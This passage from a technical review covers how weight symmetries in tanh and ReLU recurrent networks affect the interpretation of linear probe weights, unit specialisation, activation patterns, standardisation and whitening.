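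The same near-linearity makes the weights hard to recover in practice. In the one-unit network, u = 0.1 with v = 1 and u = 0.2 with v = 0.5 have the same product. For an input of 1, their outputs are 0.0997 and 0.0987, about 1% apart. The two networks are distinguishable by the theorem, but might not be from slightly noisy measurements. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes more generally how weights can remain exactly identifiable while the smallest singular value of the relevant Jacobian becomes very small, so that some change to the weights has almost no effect on the function. Albertini and Sontag list the effect of noise as a problem for further research.

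Recording the inputs to tanh is worthwhile before interpreting a concentrated probe weight. If they rarely exceed a few tenths in magnitude, tanh fixes the axes in principle but does little to make training align anything with them, so the concentration probably has some other cause.

### Deleting couplings from trained tanh networks

Dräger's results concern which parts of the recurrent matrix a trained tanh network needs for its task. They could be mistaken for evidence that rotation doesn't change what such a network computes, because he works in rotated coordinates and some of his changes to the weights leave performance intact.

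His coordinates come from the Schur decomposition, which writes any real square matrix as W = QTQᵀ, where Q is orthogonal and T is upper triangular apart from 2×2 blocks on the diagonal for complex pairs of eigenvalues. The diagonal holds the eigenvalues, and the entries above it are one-way couplings through which later coordinates drive earlier ones. The matrix [[0.9, −0.4], [0, 0.5]] from the linear example already has this form, with its decay rates on the diagonal and −0.4 as the coupling through which unit 2 drives unit 1. Eigenvectors would give even simpler coordinates, but they can be nearly parallel, which makes the results numerically unstable. The Schur axes avoid this problem because they are always at right angles.

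Dräger orders the coordinates by eigenvalue magnitude and divides them into a leading group, with magnitudes at least 0.9 times the largest, and a trailing group. He then deletes either all the couplings within one group or all those from the trailing group into the leading one, and converts the edited T back with QTQᵀ. He does not change U and V, and the network never runs with a rotated state.

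In the copy task, a network reads eight symbols, each made of eight values of +1 or −1, and then has to keep reproducing the sequence without any input. Dräger scored the signs of the first 128 symbols it generated, so guessing would give 0.5. One 72-unit network, which started training from an orthogonal recurrent matrix, gave these results:

| Couplings deleted | Replay accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
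| Within the trailing group | 1.00 |
| Within the leading group | 0.876 |
| From the trailing group into the leading group | 0.639 |
| All of the above | 0.624 |

Dräger calls the harmless deletion a candidate approximate invariance, restricted to the task. This is compatible with Albertini and Sontag's theorems, which concern networks whose outputs match exactly on every input sequence, while the edited network only has to reproduce the right signs on the sequences in the task.

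The harmless set was also small. The leading group contained 64 of the 72 dimensions, matching the number of values to remember, and the trailing group contained the other 8. There were therefore at most 28 couplings within the trailing group, compared with 512 from it into the leading group. Dräger repeated the analysis with thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95 and got the same accuracies, but this result was almost certain because the groups had the same sizes at all three thresholds.

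A second 72-unit network kept perfect accuracy under every deletion shown. Its training method had kept the recurrent matrix almost free of these couplings, so there was very little to delete.

The pattern changed with the task. Dräger trained three 64-unit networks on each of three tasks: remembering three switchable bits (the flip-flop task), generating sine waves at a requested frequency, and accumulating inputs according to a context signal (integration). He measured error as the fraction of the target's variance that the output failed to explain, so an error above 1 is worse than always outputting the target's average. Before any deletion, the error averaged about 0.01 or less on each task. Removing the couplings within the trailing group, which had been harmless in the copy network, raised the error by 0.05 on the flip-flop task, 0.94 on integration and 2.08 on sine generation. Removing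 the couplings into the leading group raised it by 0.09, 0.37 and 1.73 respectively.

These are small single-layer networks on simple tasks, and Dräger makes no claim about gated or larger models. He also points out that a trained network may use only a few directions of its hidden space. A deletion could then be harmless because the network's activity never reaches the deleted couplings during the task. He did not measure how much of the activity reached them.

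## Cognitive-task networks: does training line features up with units?

Tanh fixes a network's unit axes, but whether features line up with them depends on training. Some of the best evidence comes from neuroscience tasks, because researchers have trained networks with different activation functions on the same tasks and then examined single units. The tasks are simplified versions of animal experiments, such as remembering a direction for a few seconds or judging which of two stimuli is stronger.

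### Twenty tasks in one network

In a 2019 paper, a team of neuroscientists studied recurrent networks of 256 units, training each network on 20 such tasks at once. Each network received stimuli through two sensory channels and a separate input indicating the task. In the Go task, it had to respond in the direction of the stimulus, and in the Anti task, in the opposite direction. Other tasks required it to compare stimuli, ignore one of the channels, or hold information across a delay.

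The team measured how much each unit took part in each task. They ran the trained network without noise on many stimulus conditions, computed the variance of the unit's activity across conditions at each time step, and averaged over time. For unit i and task A, this task variance is

TV_i(A) = mean over t of Var_j[r_i(j, t)],

where r_i(j, t) is the unit's activity at time t in condition j. A unit that only signals which task is running has zero task variance, because its activity is the same in every condition of that task.

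The team divided each unit's task variances by the largest of them, grouped units with similar profiles, and found about 15 clusters. In one pair of tasks, the network has to attend to one channel and ignore the other. When the team ablated the units that varied mainly in the first of these tasks, the network could no longer perform that task, but the other tasks they checked were unaffected.

Here the features align with groups of units rather than with single units. Units in the same cluster can prefer different stimulus directions, so a probe for direction would probably spread its weight over much of the cluster. The weights also depend on which task the probe's data come from. A ridge probe with an unpenalised intercept gives zero weight to any unit whose activity is constant in the probe's training data, so probes trained on the Go and Anti tasks could give weight to different units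 of the same network.

To compare two tasks, the team used the fractional task variance,

FTV_i(A, B) = (TV_i(A) − TV_i(B)) / (TV_i(A) + TV_i(B)),

which is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A and −1 for one that varies only in task B. They also multiplied the recorded activity by a random orthogonal matrix and computed these scores again, and the distributions were clearly different. A two-unit example shows why. If unit 1 has variance 1 in task A and 0 in task B, and unit 2 has the reverse, their scores are 1 and −1. After a 45-degree rotation of the recordings, each coordinate has variance 0.5 in both tasks, so both scores are 0. The specialisation was therefore a property of the stored units, and an arbitrary set of axes would not have shown it.

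### The activation function made the largest difference

The team then trained 256 networks, varying the activation function, the architecture, the starting weights and the strength of penalties on weights and activity. The four activation functions were ReLU, softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), tanh, and a rectified tanh that replaces tanh's negative outputs with zero. Among the networks that learned all 20 tasks, more than 80% of those with softplus or ReLU had more than five clusters, while about 80% of those with tanh or rectified tanh had two, the minimum that the clustering method allowed. In the tanh networks, most units took part in both tasks of a pair to a similar degree.

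None of the plain recurrent networks with tanh or rectified tanh learned all 20 tasks, so all the successful networks with those activation functions were gated (GRUs). The softplus and ReLU results include both plain and gated networks. But architecture affected the number of clusters much less than the activation function did, so gating probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The team also trained some ReLU networks on one task after another, with a penalty on changing weights that earlier tasks relied on. For the two channel-selection tasks, most units in these networks were mixed rather than specialised. So knowing that a network uses ReLU isn't enough to predict how concentrated its probe weights will be.

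### Different circuits for the same task

Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, asked whether such differences reflect different ways of solving a task. They trained plain recurrent networks of 100 units with ReLU, sigmoid (a steep logistic function) or tanh, using each activation function both with and without Dale's law, a biological constraint that makes each unit either excitatory or inhibitory. They trained 100 networks of each of the six designs and analyzed the best 50. In the main task, a network received evidence about motion and color, each pointing left or right, and a cue that indicated which one to use.

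To compare single units, they treated each unit's responses over all trials and time steps as one long vector, reduced these vectors to their main components and plotted each unit as a point. Units from ReLU and sigmoid networks formed a cross, which suggests that most of them responded strongly in one way rather than in a blend of ways. Units from tanh networks formed a large central group with a few distant outliers. A probe could well put large weights on those outliers, so some single units may stand out in tanh networks too.

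The tanh networks also differed from the others when Tolmachev and Engel compared whole hidden states and allowed linear combinations of units. The difference was therefore not only in how the same set of states lined up with individual units. Randomly initialised networks already showed some of this difference, and training increased it.

Tolmachev and Engel then fitted an eight-node circuit to the activity and behavior of ten networks of each design. In the ReLU and sigmoid circuits, the cue inhibited the nodes that carried the irrelevant evidence. In the tanh circuits, the cue pushed those nodes so far into the flat upper part of tanh that further input barely changed their activity.

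The two mechanisms should respond differently to irrelevant stimuli stronger than any in training. A strong enough stimulus should overcome inhibition, but it should only push a saturated tanh node further into saturation. As expected, strong irrelevant stimuli in the simulations biased the choices of ReLU and sigmoid networks but had no effect on those of tanh networks. Equal performance on the training task therefore does not by itself justify comparing probe weights between networks with different activation functions, since the same variable may have a different role in each.

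Tanh doesn't always favour mixed units either. Tolmachev and Engel point out that three tanh units are enough for the three-bit flip-flop task. A tanh unit that feeds back to itself with weight 2 has stable values near 0.96 and −0.96, so it can hold one bit indefinitely. A single ReLU unit can't do this. With a self-weight above 1, it either falls to zero or grows without limit, and a ReLU network needs several units to store each bit. A probe on the three-unit tanh network would need only one nonzero weight per bit, though a larger trained tanh network could still spread each bit over many units.

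### Why non-negative units might specialise

In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for specialised units. They consider a layer that encodes several variables linearly, allows every variable to be recovered exactly, and has only non-negative activity. Among all such codes, they look for the one that minimises the average squared activity plus a penalty on squared weights.

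Take two variables s_1 and s_2 that have mean zero and are uncorrelated. A mixed unit has activity w_1s_1 + w_2s_2 + b, where the offset b must be just large enough to prevent negative values. Two separate units have activities w_1s_1 + b′ and w_2s_2 + b″, with offsets chosen in the same way. The average squared activity of a unit is its variance plus its squared offset. The variances add up to the same total in both cases, so the mixed unit is cheaper when

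b² < b′² + b″².

Suppose both weights are positive. If s_1 and s_2 sometimes reach their lowest values together, the mixed unit needs an offset of b′ + b″. The square of that offset exceeds b′² + b″², so separate units have a lower penalty. If the two variables never reach their lowest values together, a smaller offset is enough, and mixing can have the lower penalty.

One mixed unit can't recover two variables, so a fair comparison needs two complete codes. Let the separate code use one unit for s_1 and one for s_2, each with weight 1. Let the mixed code use the same axes rotated by 45 degrees, with units for 0.71(s_1 + s_2) and 0.71(s_1 − s_2). The rotation leaves the penalty on weights unchanged, so only activity matters. Here is the total average squared activity for two sets of four equally likely states:

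| States (s_1, s_2) | Separate units | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 3 | 2 |

The variables are uncorrelated in both rows. In the first row, every combination of extreme values occurs, and separate units are more efficient. In the second, each variable can be extreme only when the other is zero, and mixed units are more efficient. The states there form a square with diagonal sides, and the mixed units line up with those sides.

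If activity can be negative, no offsets are needed and the preference disappears. Both codes then have values of 2 in the first row and 1 in the second, because rotation preserves squared length. This may partly explain why tanh networks, whose units can go negative, show less specialisation.

The general theorem of Dorrell and colleagues covers any number of variables, including correlated ones. It implies that separate units are optimal whenever every pair of variables can take all combinations of extreme values, even if the variables are correlated. For example, if the four states in the first row occur with unequal probabilities, so that s_1 and s_2 have a correlation of 0.9 but still have mean zero, the totals remain 4 and 6. Dorrell and colleagues also constructed a dataset in which removing a single point changed the optimal code from separate to mixed.

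Because the theorem requires exact recovery, even a combination of extremes that occurs once in a million examples must be encoded without negative activity. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some reconstruction error, very improbable points no longer affected the optimal code. For a trained network, the condition presumably concerns the combinations that occur often enough to affect learning.

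### Testing the range condition in recurrent networks

Dorrell and colleagues also trained ReLU recurrent networks with penalties on activity and weights. One task was to produce two cosine waves at different frequencies. When the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, the waves eventually came close to every combination of values, and separate units encoded the two waves. When one frequency was a whole-number multiple of the other, many combinations never occurred, and units mixed the two waves.

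In a more varied test, they trained ReLU networks on the activity of randomly initialised tanh networks. They chose inputs that made the variables in the data more dependent, while either keeping or removing the extreme combinations. Removing those combinations reduced specialisation, but increasing the dependence while keeping them left specialisation mostly intact. This is good evidence that the linear theory gives useful predictions for some nonlinear recurrent networks, although these networks had the penalties that the theory assumes.

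Their experiments also show that units can seem mixed when they are not. They trained a linear recurrent network with non-negative activity to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit encoded one object. An analyst who knew about only two of the objects would find units that appeared to respond to both but actually encoded the third. So spread-out probe weights may mean that the analyst has left out a variable, rather than that the network mixes the ones being studied.

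The theory doesn't fully explain the results from the 20-task networks. Rectified tanh is never negative, yet most networks that used it had only two clusters. Changing the penalty on activity, or leaving it out, also made relatively little difference. The 2019 team suggested that activation functions that don't level off for large inputs encourage clustering, but didn't establish why. Tolmachev and Engel's results complicate that suggestion, because the sigmoid also levels off, yet the units in their sigmoid networks looked more like ReLU units than tanh units in the motion and color task.

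Tanh can also draw activity toward particular axes without a non-negativity constraint. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small feedforward networks to reconstruct images, using activation functions that apply tanh along axes other than the stored units. Activity clustered along or directly between those axes, not around the stored units. Bird avoided Adam and other choices that might favour some axes, so the activation function is the likely cause. But activity clustered around an axis doesn't have to represent a single variable, so this result is compatible with broadly tuned tanh units in the 20-task networks.

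Other researchers have found no notable difference between ReLU and other activation functions, such as tanh. *Leakage and Second-Order Dynamics Improve Hippocampal RNN Replay* (2026) lists several such studies of recurrent navigation models, some of them concerning grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations. Tolmachev and Engel, by contrast, cite work in which units resembling grid cells emerged with ReLU but not with tanh. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. One of the listed studies mostly used tanh but switched to ReLU to get sparse, localised activity, the property most relevant to single-unit probe weights.

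### Shared dynamics, different units

Networks can solve a task in the same way and still have very different probe weights. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. Each network had one of four architectures, one plain and three gated, and used either tanh or ReLU. The networks also differed in size, weight penalty and random starting weights.

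Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared hidden states with SVCCA, which discards directions with little variance and then finds the linear combinations of units in two networks that correlate best. Networks with the same architecture or activation function tended to have similar states. A trained and an untrained network of the same type could be more alike than two trained networks of different types, so a high similarity score doesn't necessarily mean that two networks have learned the same thing.

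Maheswaranathan and colleagues then examined fixed points, which are states that stay the same under constant input. In the flip-flop task, a representative network stored the eight combinations of three bits as eight stable fixed points, roughly at the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them directed the state from one corner to another. Graphs of which fixed points led to which were very similar across architectures and activation functions. But Tolmachev and Engel note that in the same study's context-dependent integration task, the fixed-point structure differed between ReLU and tanh networks.

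Neither comparison shows whether features line up with units, because SVCCA scores and the graph of fixed points stay the same when one network's recordings are rotated. The edges of the cube could run along three units, so that a probe for each bit would need only one weight, or along three directions spread over all the units. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes how networks trained on many neuroscience-style tasks can collapse to effectively the same minimal solution. This is a reason to expect similar dynamics across networks, but not similar probe weights on any particular unit.

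### Comparing probe weights across random starts

Brown and colleagues, whose image classifiers couldn't recover from a random rotation, also found that networks trained from different random starts don't end up with matching units. To measure the match, they paired the units of a layer in one network with those in another, choosing the pairing with the largest total covariance in activity.

They used the measure to interpret an earlier finding. Other researchers had reordered the units of one wide image classifier to match another's and then averaged the two networks' weights. This added less than 2 percentage points of error on the CIFAR-10 benchmark. Brown and colleagues found that averaging worked better as networks became wider, but the correlation between paired units stayed almost constant, so better averaging was not evidence of better-matched units. The match improved considerably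 when they froze a few early layers to be identical in both networks.

These were feedforward classifiers, and small recurrent networks may be more consistent. In the 20-task study, the distribution of fractional task variance in one network closely matched the average over 20 networks. This shows that different random starts produced similar proportions of specialised and mixed units, but not that each unit had a counterpart in the other networks.

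Across random starts, it therefore makes more sense to compare how concentrated the probe weights are than to compare them unit by unit. Each network also needs its own baseline from randomly rotated recordings. A unit-by-unit comparison first requires pairing units by their responses to the same inputs. In tanh networks, the pairing must also allow sign flips, which Brown and colleagues' measure doesn't.

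## ReLU networks and the problem of unit scale

The scale of each unit's activation in a ReLU network is arbitrary, which makes it difficult to pair the units of two networks. Since ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for every positive α, a unit's activation can be made ten times larger without changing the network's output, as long as every weight applied to it is divided by ten. Pairing doesn't require sign flips, because ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently.

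To do this in a recurrent network, choose a positive factor for each unit and put the factors on the diagonal of a matrix D. Then replace W by DWD⁻¹, U by DU, b by Db and V by VD⁻¹. If the previous state in the new network is Dh_{t-1}, the next state is

ReLU(DWD⁻¹Dh_{t-1} + DUx_t + Db) = ReLU(D(Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t + b)) = Dh_t,

and the output is VD⁻¹Dh_t = Vh_t, exactly as before. A starting state of zero needs no adjustment, while D must also multiply any other starting state.

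Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, prove that this positive scaling symmetry holds for any number of recurrent layers and that no other unit-by-unit rescaling is possible. Each layer of a feedforward network can have its own factors, but a recurrent unit must keep the same factor throughout the sequence because all the time steps share the same U.

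Making unit 1 ten times larger in a two-unit network with W = [[0.5, 0.3], [0.2, 0.4]] changes the recurrent matrix to [[0.5, 3], [0.02, 0.4]]. Each unit's connection to itself is unchanged, the connection from unit 2 to unit 1 is ten times stronger, and the reverse connection is ten times weaker. Someone looking for strong connections would describe the two networks very differently, although their outputs are identical. Probe weights also depend on unit scale. The rule for changing coordinates gives w′ = D⁻¹w, so an unpenalised probe's weight on unit 1 falls tenfold.

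In Godfrey and colleagues' geometric description of the symmetry, the positive half of each unit's axis is a ray from the origin, and ReLU permits exactly the linear changes that map this set of rays to itself. ReLU therefore fixes the directions of the axes but not the scale along them. Rescaling a ReLU network changes the magnitudes of unpenalised probe weights and preserves their signs, whereas in a tanh network the magnitudes are fixed and the signs are arbitrary.

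ReLU units that never switch off are an exception. If two units stay between 4 and 6 on the data of interest, they behave like linear units there, and a 45-degree rotation turns them into one coordinate between 5.7 and 8.5 and another between −1.4 and 1.4. Adding 2 to the second coordinate's bias keeps it positive, and the other biases and a readout intercept can cancel the extra 2. The rotated network then gives the same outputs on that data. Before relying on ReLU to fix a unit's axis, it helps to check how often the unit is zero.

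Tanh and LSTM units lack this exact freedom, but they can still differ greatly in scale. A tanh unit whose inputs stay within 0.05 of zero varies about a twentieth as much as one that swings between −1 and 1. An unpenalised probe needs a weight about 20 times larger on the first unit for it to contribute as much as the second. LSTM hidden units, which also stay between −1 and 1, can differ in the same way.

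### Three probes on two units

Three small examples show different ways a weight can mislead. In all three, the variables s, s_1, s_2 and n are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance 1. ReLU units can't be negative, but adding a constant to a unit changes only the probe's intercept, so the examples leave the constants out.

In the first example, the probe has to predict s_1 + s_2 from two units that hold 0.1·s_1 and s_2. The only exact solution gives them weights of 10 and 1. The first weight is larger only because it offsets the factor of 0.1. Each unit supplies one term of the sum, and the terms vary equally, so ranking the units by weight would overstate the first unit's contribution.

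In the second example, the units hold s and 0.1·s, and the probe has to predict s. Any weights with w_1 + 0.1w_2 = 1 work, including (1, 0), (0, 10) and (0.5, 5). A light ridge penalty selects the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which is the point on this line closest to the origin:

w = (1, 0.1)/(1 + 0.01) = (0.99, 0.099).

Suppose two units carry the same signal s, but the first is ten times larger. In a lightly penalised ridge probe for s, the first unit contributes 0.99·s to the prediction and the second contributes 0.0099·s. In general, when several units carry the same signal, such a probe's weights are proportional to unit scale, so their contributions are proportional to its square. In a ReLU network, the second unit can be made 100 times larger without changing the network's outputs, and this would reverse the two contributions. An L1 penalty would give the smaller unit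 a weight of exactly zero.

Scale therefore has opposite effects on probe weights in these two examples. A unit with large activations gets a small weight when no other unit carries its signal, but a large weight when a ridge penalty favors it over redundant units with smaller activations. So you can't correct for scale by assuming that large weights belong to units with small activations.

The third example comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). The first unit holds s + n, the second holds n, and the probe must predict s. It subtracts the second unit from the first, so the weights are 1 and −1. The second unit's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, although the second unit is uncorrelated with s and only cancels n.

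A unit with no signal can even get the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have average values of 1.5 and −1.5 on one channel and the same average on a second channel. Within each class, the channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. This weighting improves prediction, raising the correlation between the classifier's output and the class from 0.83 with the first channel alone to 0.92.

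### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to ask how each unit varies with the probe's output. Subtract the average from every hidden state and write the probe's output as ŝ = w·h. Then look for a vector a that satisfies

h = aŝ + ε,

where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. Multiplying both sides by ŝ and averaging over the data removes the last term and leaves Cov(h, ŝ) = a·Var(ŝ). If Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, then Cov(h, ŝ) = Σw and Var(ŝ) = wᵀΣw. The activation pattern is therefore

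a = Σw / (wᵀΣw).

Each entry is the slope from a simple regression of one unit on the probe's output.

For units s + n and n, the covariance matrix Σ is [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. Multiplying it by the weights w = (1, −1) gives (1, 0), and the probe's output has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). This is correct, since only the first unit contains the signal. The strength of n doesn't affect the pattern, because its contributions to Σw cancel.

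Haufe and colleagues tested the method on simulated brain recordings with 64 channels. The signal made up 10% of each recording, a distractor 60% and other noise 30%. The weights of a logistic classifier trained without a penalty correlated with the signal's true pattern at 0.44. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65 and an L2 penalty to 0.76. Patterns computed from the same classifiers correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99. This was a favourable test because the simulation mixed its components linearly, as the method assumes, but the gap is still large.

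The simulation also suggests that a sparse probe doesn't solve the problem. The L1 classifier gave substantial weight to an area that contained the distractor but no signal. Haufe and colleagues point out that sparse weights can extract a signal spread over many channels, and that extracting a signal from a single channel may require many nonzero weights.

For an ordinary least-squares probe, the pattern is proportional to each unit's covariance with the property itself, so it can be computed without training the probe. If the property has two classes, this covariance is proportional to the difference between the unit's average activations in the two classes. Antverg and Belinkov used such differences to rank units. The shortcut is not exact for penalised or logistic probes.

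Patterns still depend on unit scale. Multiplying a ReLU unit by ten multiplies its pattern entry by ten. In the first example, the pattern is (0.05, 0.5) and the weights are (10, 1), so they rank the units in opposite orders, even though the two units contribute equally. Brain researchers have less reason to worry about this, because electrodes of the same kind all measure voltage, while the units of a ReLU network have no common scale.

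The correlation between a unit and the probe's output equals the unit's pattern entry multiplied by the output's standard deviation and divided by the unit's standard deviation. The table compares this correlation with the other measures, including the standardised weight, which is the probe weight multiplied by the unit's standard deviation.

| Units | Target | Weights | Standardised weights | Pattern | Correlation with probe output |
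|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1·s_1 and s_2 | s_1 + s_2 | 10, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.05, 0.5 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| s and 0.1·s | s | 0.99, 0.099 | 0.99, 0.0099 | 1, 0.1 | 1, 1 |
| s + n and n | s | 1, −1 | 1.41, −1 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0 |

Only correlation gives the units equal values in the first two rows and gives the signal-free unit zero in the third. However, a unit's correlation falls when the unit also carries strong unrelated signals. In Haufe and colleagues' simulation, each channel's correlation with the class recovered the true pattern less well (0.87) than its covariance did. For a ReLU network, correlations still seem preferable, since covariances depend on arbitrary scales.

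Neither patterns nor correlations show whether the network uses a unit. If singular subjects tend to appear with singular objects in the data, a unit that tracks only the object's number will also correlate with a probe for the subject's number. A unit with a pattern entry of zero can still be essential. If one unit carries s + n, a second carries n, and the network's readout subtracts the second from the first to get s, then ablating the second unit leaves n in the output.

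### Standardising before or after the fit

The positive scaling symmetry does not change standardised weights when the probe has no penalty, because multiplying a unit by α divides its weight by α and multiplies its standard deviation by α. The same correction applies to a network's own connections. Researchers used unit activity to scale connection weights in an LSTM language model discussed later.

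A standardised weight measures a unit's typical contribution over the whole dataset, so it can understate the importance of a unit that is rarely active but has a large effect when it is. Suppose a unit equals 1 on one step in 10,000 and 0 otherwise. Its standard deviation is about 0.01, so a probe weight of 5 becomes a standardised weight of 0.05. But on that one step, the unit adds 5 to the prediction.

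Standardising after a ridge fit can't undo the effect of the penalty. In the second example, the standardised weights are 0.99 and 0.0099, which correctly describe how the probe predicts. But the first unit's weight is larger only because its activations were on a larger scale. If you divide each unit by its standard deviation before fitting, the two units become identical and the ridge probe gives each a weight of 0.5.

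This choice also singles out the unit axes. Ridge regression on standardised units minimises the squared error plus

λ(σ_1²w_1² + … + σ_d²w_d²),

where σ_i is unit i's standard deviation and w_i is the weight on the original unit. Ordinary ridge weights rotate with the hidden states, but a rotation changes this penalty. For example, suppose two uncorrelated variables have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and each lies along its own unit. Standardising the units makes the variables equally large. If you rotate the states by 45 degrees first, both coordinates have a standard deviation of 7.1, and standardising them leaves one variable ten times larger than the other. The ridge probe then penalises the smaller variable much more heavily than it would have in the original axes.

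In a linear network with arbitrary axes, standardising the units before fitting the probe introduces a preference for particular axes that the network doesn't have. Standardising is much better justified in a ReLU network, where the axes are fixed but the scale of each unit is arbitrary. Rescaling a unit leaves each product σ_iw_i unchanged, so the penalty, like the network's output, doesn't depend on the units' scales. A comparison with random rotations should standardise the original units once, rotate the result, and fit an ordinary ridge probe without standardising again. Without the initial standardisation, arbitrary differences in scale would determine how much each unit contributes to the rotated axes.

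### Whitening removes correlations but not rotations

Whitening multiplies the centred hidden states by a matrix that gives every new coordinate a variance of 1, as standardising does, and also removes the correlations between coordinates. Σ then becomes the identity matrix, and the pattern formula reduces to a = w/(wᵀw). Weights and patterns are therefore proportional, so they no longer contradict each other in the third example.

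Whitening does not determine the probe weights, because any rotation of whitened states is also white. If z has covariance I and Q is a rotation, then Qz has covariance QIQᵀ = I. Whitening the states (s + n, n) could give (s, n), where a probe for s has weights (1, 0). It could equally give (0.71(s + n), 0.71(s − n)), where the weights are (0.71, 0.71).

A common way to whiten is to multiply by the symmetric matrix Σ^(−1/2), which keeps each new coordinate as close as possible to its original unit. In this example, the new coordinates are (2s + n)/√5 and (2n − s)/√5, and the probe's weights are 0.89 and −0.45. The second coordinate is mostly n but includes some of s, so its weight is not the weight of the original second unit. Rescaling the ReLU units before whitening would generally rotate these coordinates too. Whitening is useful for comparing whole hidden states but is a poor way to find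 out which unit matters.

### Scaling, duplication and addition

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) study what else can change inside a feedforward network with one hidden layer while its function stays the same. They catalogue a broad class of symmetries and prove that all of them affect the hidden units through three operations: scaling existing features, duplicating them and adding new ones. A feature here is a unit's activity across all inputs. They don't claim that their catalogue covers every pair of networks with the same function.

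Duplication replaces one unit with several copies, like the redundant tanh units described earlier. In a ReLU network the copies can also have different scales, so networks that compute the same function can have ridge probes with almost any degree of concentration. If one of ten copies is ten times larger than each of the others, it supplies 100/109 of the probe's prediction, or 92%, instead of the tenth it would supply if all ten had the same scale.

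Addition introduces either units whose effects on the output cancel or a unit that the readout ignores. An added unit can compute any feature that a unit of its kind can compute, so it can mislead a probe in the same way as a unit in a tanh network that isn't observable.

ReLU also allows combinations that have no counterpart in tanh networks. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, three units that hold the positive parts of p, q and −p − q have the same sum as three units that hold the positive parts of −p, −q and p + q. With p = 1 and q = 2, both sums are 3. No reordering or rescaling turns one set of three units into the other. A recurrent network would allow this swap only if every unit that receives input from these three weighted them equally, or if other units made up the difference. Still, the swap shows that ReLU fixes individual units less firmly than tanh does.

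This freedom also affects measures that use the whole hidden layer. Theiss and colleagues computed the similarity between hidden states for every pair of inputs and compared the matrix of similarities with a reference matrix, as researchers do when comparing networks with brains. If the inputs satisfy an independence condition, which usually holds when there are few inputs with many dimensions, the similarity matrix of a wide enough ReLU network can have almost any correlation with the reference, from near −1 to near 1, without the network's function changing. For ten inputs, 44 units beyond the minimum are enough for the full range.

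### How minimum-norm selection fixes scale

Theiss and colleagues show that a rule for choosing among equivalent networks can remove much of this freedom. One rule selects the network with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. Consider a single ReLU unit whose incoming weights, including the bias, have length r and whose readout weights have length c. Rescaling by α changes its share of the sum to

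α²r² + c²/α².

The total is smallest when its two terms are equal, at α² = c/r. For example, a unit with r = 10 and c = 0.1 has a total of 100.01. Dividing its activity by ten makes both lengths 1 and reduces the total to 2. The product rc stays at 1, because the network's function depends on it.

Among the equivalent networks that Theiss and colleagues consider, the rule also eliminates the added features. Each remaining feature then affects the similarity matrix in proportion to its contribution to the network's function. Under further conditions, every minimum-norm network has the same similarity matrix, however many units it has.

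But the rule doesn't determine a probe's weight on a single unit, because a minimum-norm network can hold a feature in one unit or divide it among many. A unit with r = c = 1 has r² + c² = 2. Two copies with r = c = 0.71 each have r² + c² = 1, so together they have the same total. An uneven split also has this total, as long as each copy is balanced and the products rc add up to 1.

The scaling part of the argument carries over to recurrent networks. For the best choice of D, the sum of each unit's squared incoming weights, including its bias, equals the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Both sums exclude the unit's connection to itself, because rescaling doesn't affect it. This doesn't establish whether training reaches this balance.

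### What training does with unequal scales

Gradient descent updates rescaled copies of a ReLU network differently, even though they compute the same function. If a unit computes u·ReLU(vx) and is active, only the product uv affects the output. The gradient for u is proportional to v and the gradient for v is proportional to u, so a small step changes uv at a rate proportional to u² + v². With u = 0.1 and v = 10, the product changes about 50 times faster than with u = v = 1. *Path-SGD* (2015) gives an example of two equivalent ReLU networks that compute very different functions after a single update, and proposes an optimiser that avoids this problem.

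*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) shows that initial scales can determine how many units learn a feature. Wang trained a two-layer feedforward network to match the output of one ReLU unit, starting from eight units with the same direction and the same contribution to the output. When all eight also had the same balance between incoming and outgoing weights, they learned the feature in equal shares. In a second network, one unit had a large outgoing weight and small incoming weights, and the other seven had the reverse. That one unit learned the feature, and the contributions of the other seven went to zero. Both networks computed the same function at the start and converged to the same function.

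The unit with small incoming weights can turn quickly toward the target, because a given change in the weights has more effect on the direction of a short vector. Once it fits the target, little error remains to train the other units. Wang proves this for gradient flow (the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero) when the inputs are normally distributed and the difference in scale is large enough.

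Under gradient flow, each unit's squared outgoing weight minus the squared length of its incoming weights stays constant. This difference is zero in a minimum-norm network, so training that starts with a nonzero difference never reaches a minimum-norm network. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, gradually shrinks the difference. In a recurrent ReLU network, the scaling symmetry implies a similar constant for each unit, computed from all its incoming and outgoing weights except its connection to itself. Adam generally doesn't preserve this constant.

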